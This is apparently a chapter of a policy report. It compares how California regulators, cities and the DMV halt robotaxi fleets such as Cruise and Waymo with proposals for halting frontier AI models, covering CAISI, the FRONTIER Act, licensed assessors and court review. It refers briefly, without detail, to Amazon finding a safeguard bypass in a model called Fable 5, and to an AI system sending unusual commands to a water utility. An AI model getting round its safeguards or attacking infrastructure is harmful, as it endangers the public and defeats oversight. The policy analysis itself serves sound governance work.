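California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for testing and deployment, under rules that date from 2014 and 2018, according to SFCTA (2025), San Francisco's county transportation authority. Companies also need permission from the California Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers. The DMV approved a wider operating area for Waymo in November 2025, but the company still needed the commission's approval for San Diego, according to CBS News. The commission gave it in August 2026, and paid rides began there the next month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pulls over, calls cops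 on juvenile riders who had ‘ghost gun’* (2026).

Cities run the fire service, control land use and manage their streets within limits that the state sets. They can also ticket illegally parked robotaxis. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* reported that San Francisco fined Waymo nearly $1 million between January 2025 and July 2026.

| Authority | Main powers over robotaxis | Can it take a fleet off the road? |
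|---|---|---|
| NHTSA (federal) | Investigations, recalls, penalties | Seldom does; recalls usually lead to a software update |
| DMV (state) | Permits for testing and deployment, with limits on area, speed and conditions | Yes, immediately |
| Utilities commission (state) | Permits to carry passengers | It can stop passenger service, but not testing |
| City or county | Parking, street closures, police and fire services, land use | No |

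### San Francisco's warnings about Cruise

San Francisco began collecting reports because the state's own data left out much of what worried the city. Companies had to report collisions to the DMV, but they didn't have to report every car that stopped in a traffic lane and stayed there. The city counted 92 unplanned stops by driverless cars between late May and December 2022. In January 2023 it objected to Cruise's expansion, partly because Cruise's remote staff had called 911 about "unresponsive" passengers who turned out to be asleep.

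By August, the fire department had logged 55 cases that year in which driverless cars interfered with its work. Some cars had driven into emergency scenes or blocked fire engines. The fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, said the cars were "not ready for prime time".

On 10 August 2023 the utilities commission nevertheless voted 3–1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. One of the three commissioners in favour had been a lawyer at Cruise. The next evening about ten Cruise cars stalled in the North Beach neighbourhood. The city asked the commission on 16 August to suspend its decision and in September to reconsider it; SFCTA lists both motions among the city's filings. The commission did not suspend the decision.

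On 17 August a Cruise car collided with a fire engine that was on its way to an emergency. The next day the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, to no more than 50 cars by day and 150 at night. Within eight days, one state agency had allowed the company to expand and another had made it reduce its fleet, and the city had no power to order either change.

### The collision and the missing part of the video

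On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi also hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car started to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Firefighters freed her from underneath it.

Cruise met DMV officials the next day. The DMV later said that the video Cruise showed them ended when the car first stopped, and that the department learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that employees had tried to play the full video to several regulators, sometimes over a poor internet connection, and had left officials to notice the dragging themselves.

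The DMV received the full footage on 13 October. On 24 October, before any hearing, it suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing with immediate effect. It found that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Two days later the company stopped its driverless service in other states too.

The fines that followed totaled about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. Cruise paid $112,500 to the utilities commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA for incomplete crash reports, and $500,000 in a criminal case in which it admitted filing a false report. Losing the permits did far more damage, because the company could no longer run its main business in its home city. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service. Cruise had by then resumed some driving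 with people behind the wheel, but it never got its California driverless permits back.

San Francisco's reports were a fair warning that Cruise's cars coped badly with unusual situations, but they did not reveal the fault that led to the suspension. The software could lose track of a person under the car. If the city had been able to ban the service in August, the robotaxi would not have been on the road on 2 October. But San Francisco also wanted to stop the expansion of Waymo, which has turned out to be much safer. A Los Angeles Times analysis of federal data found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling (*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026). The DMV was able to look at Cruise's footage and suspend only Cruise.

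The state also took 22 days to act, half of them before it had the full footage. A suspension can take effect within minutes of an official's decision, but this decision depended on evidence held by the company under investigation. Requiring developers to hand over complete, unedited recordings within a day of a serious injury would have saved more time than any change to the suspension procedure.

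### What AB 1777 gave to cities

State legislators responded in 2024 by passing Assembly Bill 1777, which lets police formally report a driverless car's traffic violations and lets emergency officials order cars out of an area, but does not give cities a veto. The California DMV needed three rounds of public comment to write the detailed rules, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. The new powers began on 1 July 2026.

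The old traffic law was written for cars with drivers. In 2025 police in San Bruno watched a Waymo make an illegal U-turn and could not write a ticket, because a ticket goes on somebody's driving licence. Officers can now issue a "notice of AV noncompliance" to the manufacturer (Los Angeles Times, *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed*, 2026). The DMV then reviews the incident. If the company cannot fix the problem, the department may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit, and it can limit where and how fast the cars drive (Jacobs, *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis*).

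This makes more sense than an ordinary ticket because a software fault can affect every car in the fleet, while a fine may teach one driver to stop making illegal U-turns. When an officer reports what a car did on one street, the DMV can ask whether the same thing is happening elsewhere, such as in Los Angeles.

The emergency power uses *geofencing*, which means drawing an electronic boundary that cars must not cross. Officials at a fire, for example, send the company a message marking the area, and the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. The company must also answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds and equip each car so that a firefighter beside it can talk to a remote operator. A company whose cars violate the boundary risks having its permit restricted or suspended, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles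 to Be Cited*.

A geofence is in effect a stop order covering a few streets for a few hours, which a local official can issue without asking the state. If a car is about to drive over a fire hose, the official can issue one without knowing what caused the problem.

### How the new powers have worked

A blackout six months before the rules took effect showed why cities wanted them. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and more than 1,500 Waymos stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve at least 63 of them by hand, according to SFCTA. The stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. CBS News reported in *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week* that city officials could not reach Waymo that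 night until Mayor Daniel Lurie called personally.

The first large test came on 4 July 2026, three days after the rules took effect, when more than 100,000 people went to the waterfront for fireworks. The city had planned a geofence. Robotaxis still stalled in the crowds, some ran out of battery, and tow trucks needed three to four hours to remove some of them, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. KQED reported that more than 30 Waymos were stuck in the event's only parking area. A car with a flat battery, or one blocked by a shuttle bus, cannot obey an order to leave within two minutes.

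In October, San Francisco set a stricter boundary for the Navy's annual Fleet Week, keeping robotaxis out of much of the northern waterfront from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m. for three days. Taxis with human drivers could still enter. Transit officials described the restrictions as "lessons learned" from July, according to KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?*. Keeping cars out is much easier than removing them from a crowd. But a planned event like Fleet Week is not an emergency, so a city that wants such a boundary may still need the companies' cooperation or its ordinary power to close streets.

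The mayor supports the technology but wants more from the state. In a July letter, he asked for companies to share live data with the city and prove in tests that their cars could handle large events. A federal bill from Representative Kevin Mullin, a San Francisco-area Democrat, would let local officials issue geofencing notices for major events as well as emergencies, according to The Voice of San Francisco's *San Francisco officials back robotaxi federal bill following Waymo incidents*. GrowSF's *Kevin Mullin Proposes Federal Robotaxi Rules* (2026) notes that the bill largely copies California's rules. The bill is unlikely to advance in the current Congress.

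California has passed a second law, Senate Bill 1246, which Governor Newsom signed on 30 September. Most of it takes effect on 1 July 2028. The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) lists its main duties: companies will have to send technicians immediately to cars that block traffic, and tell cities where their cars are during a systemwide failure. City attorneys will be able to sue for up to $10,000 per vehicle when a robotaxi blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes.

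That penalty looks too small to change much. If the three Waymos known to have hindered emergency services during the blackout had each done so for more than half an hour, San Francisco could have collected at most $30,000. Waymo has paid far more than that in parking fines. The duty to send technicians should help more, since the city had nobody to move the cars in December.

### The freeway order of November 2026

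The state can order halts that a city cannot. It did so most recently on 11 November 2026, when the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California because they "pose an imminent hazard to public safety", as CBS News reported in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restriction covers both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit, so Waymo cannot avoid it by classifying its trips as tests.

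Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. It started driving on California freeways in November 2025, paused in May after cars entered construction zones, and resumed in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. On 6 November it narrowed its freeway operations to avoid lane closures. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reported that three Waymo cars drove through lanes coned off by road crews three days after that change. The DMV issued its order two days later. The DMV also cited a Waymo that tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic in San Francisco.

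The DMV acted on near misses involving a handful of road workers, with no collisions or injuries. That is far short of the mass-casualty risk that most of the federal AI proposals require. Acting was reasonable because the order was mild. Waymo still carries passengers on ordinary streets, and it may test on freeways with a person behind the wheel. Congress could similarly let officials restrict one function of a model on fairly modest evidence, and require a mass-casualty risk only for taking the whole model offline.

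The order has no fixed end date and lasts until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo voluntarily suspended freeway service in other states, so the California order also affected passengers in Phoenix and Miami.

Federal action came later, on 19 November, when Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One covers about 4,500 cars after 11 of them entered closed freeway lanes from 1 October on, and Waymo was still working on the remedy. Recalls alone have not always solved such problems. Waymo updated about 3,000 cars in late 2025 because they were passing stopped school buses, but most of the recorded violations happened after it said it had installed the fix. NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 into whether the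 update had failed. The DMV can keep cars off the freeway until a fix has been shown to work.

### Other ways for a city to object

Santa Monica, a city beside Los Angeles, used its control over land. Residents complained that Waymos beeped through the night as they reversed in and out of two charging sites. In December 2025 the city called the sites a public nuisance and told Waymo and its charging partner to stop using them overnight. Waymo sued, and the city filed its own suit. The dispute was only about where and when the cars could charge. A city that closed enough depots could make a robotaxi service slower and more expensive, because the company needs depots fairly close to its passengers, but the company could still rent a garage in the next town.

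Boston city councillors proposed an ordinance in 2025 to require a human safety operator in every self-driving car, which would amount to a ban on robotaxis as Waymo runs them. New York City issues its own testing permits, and in August 2025 it let Waymo test up to eight cars with a person behind the wheel. Such a permit lets a city start with a few cars and watch what happens. But if every city issued its own, a trip across Los Angeles County might pass through several sets of rules.

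Texas has barred its cities from regulating self-driving cars since 2017. When cameras on Austin's school buses recorded Waymos driving past while children were getting on or off, the school district asked the company to stay off the roads at the start and end of the school day. Waymo refused. The district had no power to halt the cars, but it had better evidence than NHTSA, the regulator with that power. Its recordings reached NHTSA and helped bring about the school-bus recall.

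### How far the lesson applies to AI models

The robotaxi cases support giving local authorities a formal way to report what they see and a narrow power to clear a particular area in an emergency. The state should keep the power to suspend a fleet, since it can compare incidents across cities, examine a company's software and tell one company from another. California's arrangement still needs a duty to respond, because the fire department's 55 reports in 2023 did not oblige the DMV to do anything. Legislators could require the DMV to answer in writing, within perhaps two weeks, whenever a fire chief reports the same fault several times.

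Local reporting would be harder for general AI models. A robotaxi has a number plate and usually a company name on its door, so a firefighter knows whom to call. The water utility in the earlier example sees only unusual commands arriving over the internet. It may not know that an AI system sent them, let alone which company developed the system. Somebody at national level would have to collect reports from many utilities and compare them with the developers' logs.

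Robotaxis also fail often in small ways. They blocked fire engines dozens of times, which gave the state a chance to act before anybody was seriously hurt, though it only partly did so. Incidents with AI models may also serve as warnings, as the Hugging Face break-in did, but the first serious misuse of a model that can help design a pathogen could be a disaster. Waiting for a pattern of minor incidents with such a model would be reckless.

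The geofence is easier to adapt. A hospital or water utility could register the addresses of its computer systems with a central authority, and in an emergency tell developers to block their hosted models from connecting to them. The developer would have a few minutes to comply, everyone else could keep using the model, and the hospital or utility would not have to prove anything about the model's general safety. Like other orders, this one would not reach a stolen or open-weight copy, and it would not stop a criminal who took the model's advice and typed the commands himself.

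The arrangement depends on the DMV, which had permits it could suspend and engineers who could judge whether a repair had worked. No American agency has both for frontier models. If Congress or a state gave cities the reporting duties and small emergency powers first, a fire chief could send in 55 reports about a model and no one would have the authority to act on them.

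## Who should make the technical judgement

A government that halts a frontier model needs the kind of technical knowledge that California's DMV has about robotaxis. The proposals differ on where this knowledge should come from, and they tend to merge four tasks: measuring what the model can do, judging how much danger that creates, deciding whether the danger justifies a halt, and checking the decision afterwards.

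The two sides in the Fable 5 dispute hardly disagreed about the measurement, but they did disagree about the risk, because Anthropic said weaker models could do what the bypass had made Fable 5 do. Testing the weaker models on the same tasks could have settled much of that disagreement, but no test can settle whether denying attackers a small advantage is worth taking a model away from hospitals.

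The Institute for Security and Technology notes that there is no agreed method for measuring loss of control or a model's ability to speed up AI research, and that even tests for cyber and biological dangers lack agreed standards. A regulator that writes its own tests will need help from AI companies, which gives those companies a chance to shape the tests.

### CAISI's money, staff and independence

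CAISI, the Commerce Department's model-testing body, is the obvious candidate to measure capabilities. It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, but Congress has never written its duties into law, and neither the companies nor other agencies have to act on its findings. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI seems to have tested Fable 5 only days before the government took it offline, but its results had little influence. The people with influence were those the president listens to, including Treasury Secretary Bessent, David Sacks, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders.

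CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer puts the year's total at about $15 million by counting half of a two-year government loan. The UK's AI Security Institute has roughly six to eight times as much money, depending on whether one counts the loan, and more than three times as many staff. A House bill would raise CAISI's budget to $20 million. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million, the figure in the draft law described in FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

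More money would help with hiring, but the people best able to test frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. In April 2026 the White House forced out a new director, Collin Burns, within days, after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report recounted in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor left after three months. Keeping evaluators away from their former employers' models would deal with the conflict of interest and lose less expertise than rejecting them altogether.

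CAISI has also lost much of its independence. In June, the month of the Fable 5 order, the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, reported in November that CAISI still had no permanent head and that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Some people think being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money.

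They have a point, because the UK institute has no regulatory powers either and owes some of its influence to connections, such as its chief technology officer also advising the prime minister. The danger is that the officials who receive the scientists' findings may also be able to suppress them. If CAISI had concluded in June that Anthropic was right about the bypass, people outside the government might never have known.

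### The security agencies and the export bureau

President Trump's executive order of 2 June gave other agencies an important part of the measuring. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* explains that the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) were to design a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and choose the threshold above which the government's voluntary reviews apply. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* warns that developers may not know where that threshold lies.

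The NSA can compare a model's exploits with those foreign hackers already use, the comparison that mattered most for Fable 5. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, want it to review powerful models before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, their bill would give the agency 30 days, extendable by another 30, and companies would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing a model. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

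The NSA belongs to the department that labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. It also uses software vulnerabilities for spying, so it has an interest in who gets a model that can find them. Its test results may still be correct, but outsiders can't check them because they are classified.

The Atlantic Council proposes dividing the work according to what each agency does best. CAISI would assess models. The Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce's export-control agency, would enforce restrictions but could impose them only on the basis of a written finding from CAISI. CISA, which helps defend water systems and power grids, would supply data on threats. The Council worries that companies will stop volunteering information if it can be used to restrict their models, so the thresholds for a review would not depend on that information.

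Under that rule, Lutnick could not have sent his June letter until CAISI had put a finding in writing. Its staff had just tested Fable 5, so they could probably have repeated Amazon's experiment on weaker models within a few days. However, CAISI and the export bureau both answer to the Commerce Secretary, who could pressure the scientists to produce a particular finding.

### A separate review agency

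Rasser wants to protect the scientists by building a new agency around CAISI's staff. Congress would give the agency's leaders fixed terms, protect its budget and require written findings. The agency would review models before release, accredit private evaluators and check companies' repairs. Its remedies would depend on the danger, and Rasser suggests a narrow bypass might call only for a patch and monitoring. If Anthropic described the Fable 5 bypass accurately, the agency's 72-hour emergency review would probably have led to that remedy. If Sacks was right, the same review would have given the government evidence it could defend.

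A fixed term does not by itself protect an official from dismissal. President Trump fired James Comey as FBI director in 2017, less than four years into a ten-year term. Congress could require good cause for dismissal, but in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) the Supreme Court struck down that protection for the single director of a powerful financial regulator. Congress might have a better chance of protecting the head of an agency that only measured capabilities and assessed risks, because that person would hold less power than one who could halt models. This is a practical reason to give the scientific work and the decision to halt a model to different people.

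### Licensed assessors under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would leave most of the testing to independent verification organisations, which Fathom hopes will form a competitive market. The FRONTIER Act's July text, from the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a developer to hire one of these organisations if, over the previous three years, the developer and its affiliates earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

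An assessor would apply for a licence by submitting a plan covering its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep up with the technology. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to find that the assessor was independent of the AI industry. A licensed assessor would have access to the developer's unredacted records, staff and systems. It would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months.

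The FRONTIER Act requires these assessors to determine whether a developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A laboratory can estimate how often a model breaks into a simulated water plant, but elected officials, rather than a private firm, should decide whether faster drug research outweighs that danger.

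The assessor must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours of concluding that one exists, so it could study the problem for weeks before reaching that conclusion without breaking the rule. The bill does not require the Secretary to answer.

Licensed assessors would be immune from almost all lawsuits over disasters caused by the models they assessed. Injured people or their families could sue only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some immunity, few small firms would agree to assess a model that might help cause a pandemic. But this immunity would leave action against the licence as the main way to discipline a careless assessor.

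The Under Secretary must revoke an assessor's licence if models it verified turn out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the assessor can show that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This gives assessors a reason to report every doubt, which is better than rewarding silence, but officials could receive so many warnings that they miss the serious ones.

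### Who chooses and pays the assessors

Anthropic's AEGIS draft would have evaluators register with the Commerce Department. They too would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that developers could pay them directly as long as the amount did not depend on the results. The FRONTIER Act leaves its assessors' conflicts of interest to later regulations. It expressly bans results-based pay only for the separate auditors who check whether large developers follow their own safety frameworks.

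A ban on results-based pay does not stop a developer from hiring a more lenient auditor the next year. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a test of a stronger remedy for factory pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Some factories chose and paid their auditors as usual. Others were assigned auditors at random, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and faced spot checks. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories they audited cut pollution.

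Congress could copy most of this. The FRONTIER Act already lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce an assessor's findings, much like a spot check. The Under Secretary could also assign assessors to developers and pay the assessors from a common fund. With only a handful of assessors and developers, random assignment would matter less than preventing developers from choosing their own assessors.

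For Fable 5, the choice of assessor could have decided the outcome. In a statement that Mowshowitz reprinted, Anthropic's Anthony Cimino said that Commerce should be able to ask a court to block a model, with the request "backed by an independent evaluator's assessment". If an evaluator hired by Anthropic had called the bypass harmless, the government would have struggled to persuade a judge, and much of the public would have distrusted the result. Anthropic has since promised to revise its draft bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Cimino said the company wanted to make clearer that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators.

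### Evaluators inside the companies

Some private assessors already work inside AI companies by invitation. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR had access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

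The comparison with banks overstates METR's independence, because a bank examiner works for the government and the bank cannot remove the examiner. METR needs both companies' continued consent. Delaying publication may be reasonable while engineers repair a flaw, but the public would not know about the danger in the meantime. Every such agreement should therefore let assessors warn officials immediately and privately.

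The SAFE AI Act draft would put government evaluators inside the companies instead. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that with only about five frontier laboratories, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from scratch. Placing ten evaluators in each of five companies would cost $20 million a year, assuming $400,000 for each person's pay, equipment and security. That equals the entire annual budget the House bill would give CAISI, but it is small compared with the cost of a mistaken shutdown. Government evaluation seems the better choice for now, with private firms doing specialised tests and checking the government's results.

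The designs assign the four tasks very differently.

| | Measures capabilities | Judges the risk | Decides on a halt | Checks the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | Amazon, with an NSA review | Senior officials | Commerce Secretary, with White House officials | Nobody outside the government before it ended |
| Atlantic Council proposal | CAISI | CAISI | Export bureau | An appeal process still to be designed |
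| Rasser's proposal | New agency and accredited evaluators | New agency | New agency | Independent validators, then the courts |
| FRONTIER Act (July bill) | Mainly licensed assessors | Assessors, then the Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary | The Secretary's own hearing; a court for final orders |
| AEGIS (draft) | Registered evaluators | Evaluators, then the Commerce Secretary | Federal judge | Presumably an appeals court |

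### Scientists who can raise the alarm

The EU's AI Act gives outside scientists a formal way to warn officials. It provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers. The panel can send the Commission's AI Office a *qualified alert* if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or if it thinks a model belongs under the Act's strictest rules. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons, but the Commission does not have to act on it.

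A qualified alert from the EU's panel is most useful when officials have missed a danger or would prefer to ignore it. In June American officials were already alarmed, and Anthropic wanted someone credible to tell them they were overreacting. The EU's panel can also advise the AI Office, but it has no formal procedure for disputing an alarm. An American panel should have one, because a mistaken halt also does harm.

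### Experts for the judge

Under AEGIS, a judge with no technical training would have to decide whether a halt was justified. Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a federal judge appoint an expert, whom both sides can question. In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer appointed four scientists to examine claims that silicone breast implants caused disease throughout the body. They took about two years to report that the evidence did not support the claims, but experts advising on an emergency request to halt a model would have perhaps two days.

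The federal court that authorises foreign-intelligence surveillance has a faster way to get expert advice. It keeps a list of outside lawyers and technical specialists who are eligible to see classified information, and can call on them in a pending case. The district court in Washington could keep a similar list of AI specialists. If the Fable 5 dispute had gone before a judge on the Friday, a specialist from that list might have tried Amazon's technique on Fable 5 and several weaker models over the weekend and reported on Monday.

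Under the FRONTIER Act, the judge would review the Secretary's decision instead of making it, and would probably defer on most technical facts. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court let nuclear regulators assume, when licensing reactors, that permanently stored waste would release no radiation. It held that courts should generally be "at [their] most deferential" when an agency makes scientific predictions within its special expertise. In *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989), a dispute over a dam, it added that when specialists disagree, an agency may rely on its own specialists' reasonable opinions. If NSA analysts thought the bypass was serious and Anthropic's engineers did not, the judge would probably accept the analysts' view.

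The agency still has to address the evidence against it. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers v. State Farm* (1983), the Court rejected regulators' decision to drop a rule requiring automatic seat belts or airbags, partly because they had not considered requiring airbags alone. A Secretary who ignored Anthropic's claim that weaker models could do the same would be open to a similar challenge. Judges also interpret the statute for themselves, as the Court confirmed in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), so they might accept the government's view of how well an exploit worked but reject its reading of "imminent".

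### When the Secretary overrules the scientists

The FRONTIER Act is right to let the Commerce Secretary make the final decision on a halt, even against the Under Secretary's advice. The decision weighs a possible attack against certain losses to people who rely on the model, and voters can hold a government responsible for getting that wrong. The bill should not, however, let the Secretary overrule the scientists without leaving a record. It does not require the Under Secretary to put any advice in writing. At the hearing, the Secretary must disclose the information the order relied on, but this need not include advice the Secretary rejected. Congress would receive the Secretary's reasons and any technical assessment, but not necessarily the Under Secretary's view.

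If the bill had been law in June, Lutnick could have issued a provisional order even if the Under Secretary had told him that weaker models could do everything described in Amazon's report. Anthropic might never have heard about that advice.

A dispute over emergency contraception shows why a written record helps. In December 2011 the head of the FDA, Margaret Hamburg, concluded that girls of any age could safely buy the pill Plan B One-Step without a prescription. The Health Secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled her, and Hamburg said publicly that she disagreed. In 2013 Judge Edward Korman called the Secretary's decision politically motivated and scientifically unjustified, and ordered the FDA to remove the age limit on this type of contraception. The women who sued would have had a much harder case if Hamburg's view had stayed private.

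Congress should require the Under Secretary to sign a separate finding on what the model can do and how much risk that adds. The Secretary could disagree with the finding but not edit it, and would have to explain the disagreement to the developer, Congress and any reviewing judge. The same rule should apply when the Secretary refuses to halt a model that the Under Secretary considers dangerous. In an extreme emergency, the finding could follow the order to halt the model by a day or two.

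This would give the scientists less power than the Atlantic Council's proposal, under which the government could not restrict a model without CAISI's finding. That veto would have been good protection against a mistaken order in June. But an administration that left CAISI without a leader or enough staff could make it unable to produce findings, and then nobody could halt a dangerous model.

### Expertise for cities and small states

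A city will rarely need to judge a frontier model, since it can seldom halt one. But it may need to know whether an AI system caused strange commands at its water plant, or whether a company's automated laboratory is safe to license. A small state with the power to seek an injunction would have a harder job, because its lawyers might have to dispute a developer's test results without an AI specialist on staff.

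Governments could share a technical office. Twenty specialists, at the same assumed cost of $400,000 each, would come to $8 million a year, or $160,000 for each of the 50 states. Local governments already share a cybersecurity centre, the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which started charging for membership after its federal funding ended in 2025. A fee would keep out some of the smallest towns, which need the help most, so each state should pay for its towns and cities.

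The federal government has offered local authorities more help with defence than with evaluation. According to Latham & Watkins, the order of 2 June also covers AI-enabled defensive tools for state and local authorities. Gottheimer has urged the administration to make sure local officials have up-to-date tools, and wants CISA to have enough staff to help local governments. These tools could help the water plant stop an attack, but a state could not use them to decide whether to ask a judge to halt the model behind it.

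Access to assessors' reports would help more with that decision. But under the July FRONTIER Act, the developer would send only redacted copies to state attorneys general who had opted in. An attorney general who thinks a redaction goes too far could ask the Under Secretary to review it, and might wait 30 days for an answer. Cities would get only the published version, with the same kinds of redaction.

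A right to request an assessment would be more useful in an emergency. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary order extra assessments but gives states no right to ask for them. In the EU, national authorities can call on the scientific panel's experts, though they may have to pay. Congress could let a state attorney general request an assessment and require a written answer within three days. Cities would apply through the shared office, which could answer simple questions itself and keep thousands of local governments from overwhelming a small federal agency. With that right, Ohio could have asked in June whether the Fable 5 bypass put its water utilities in more danger than the models already on sale did.
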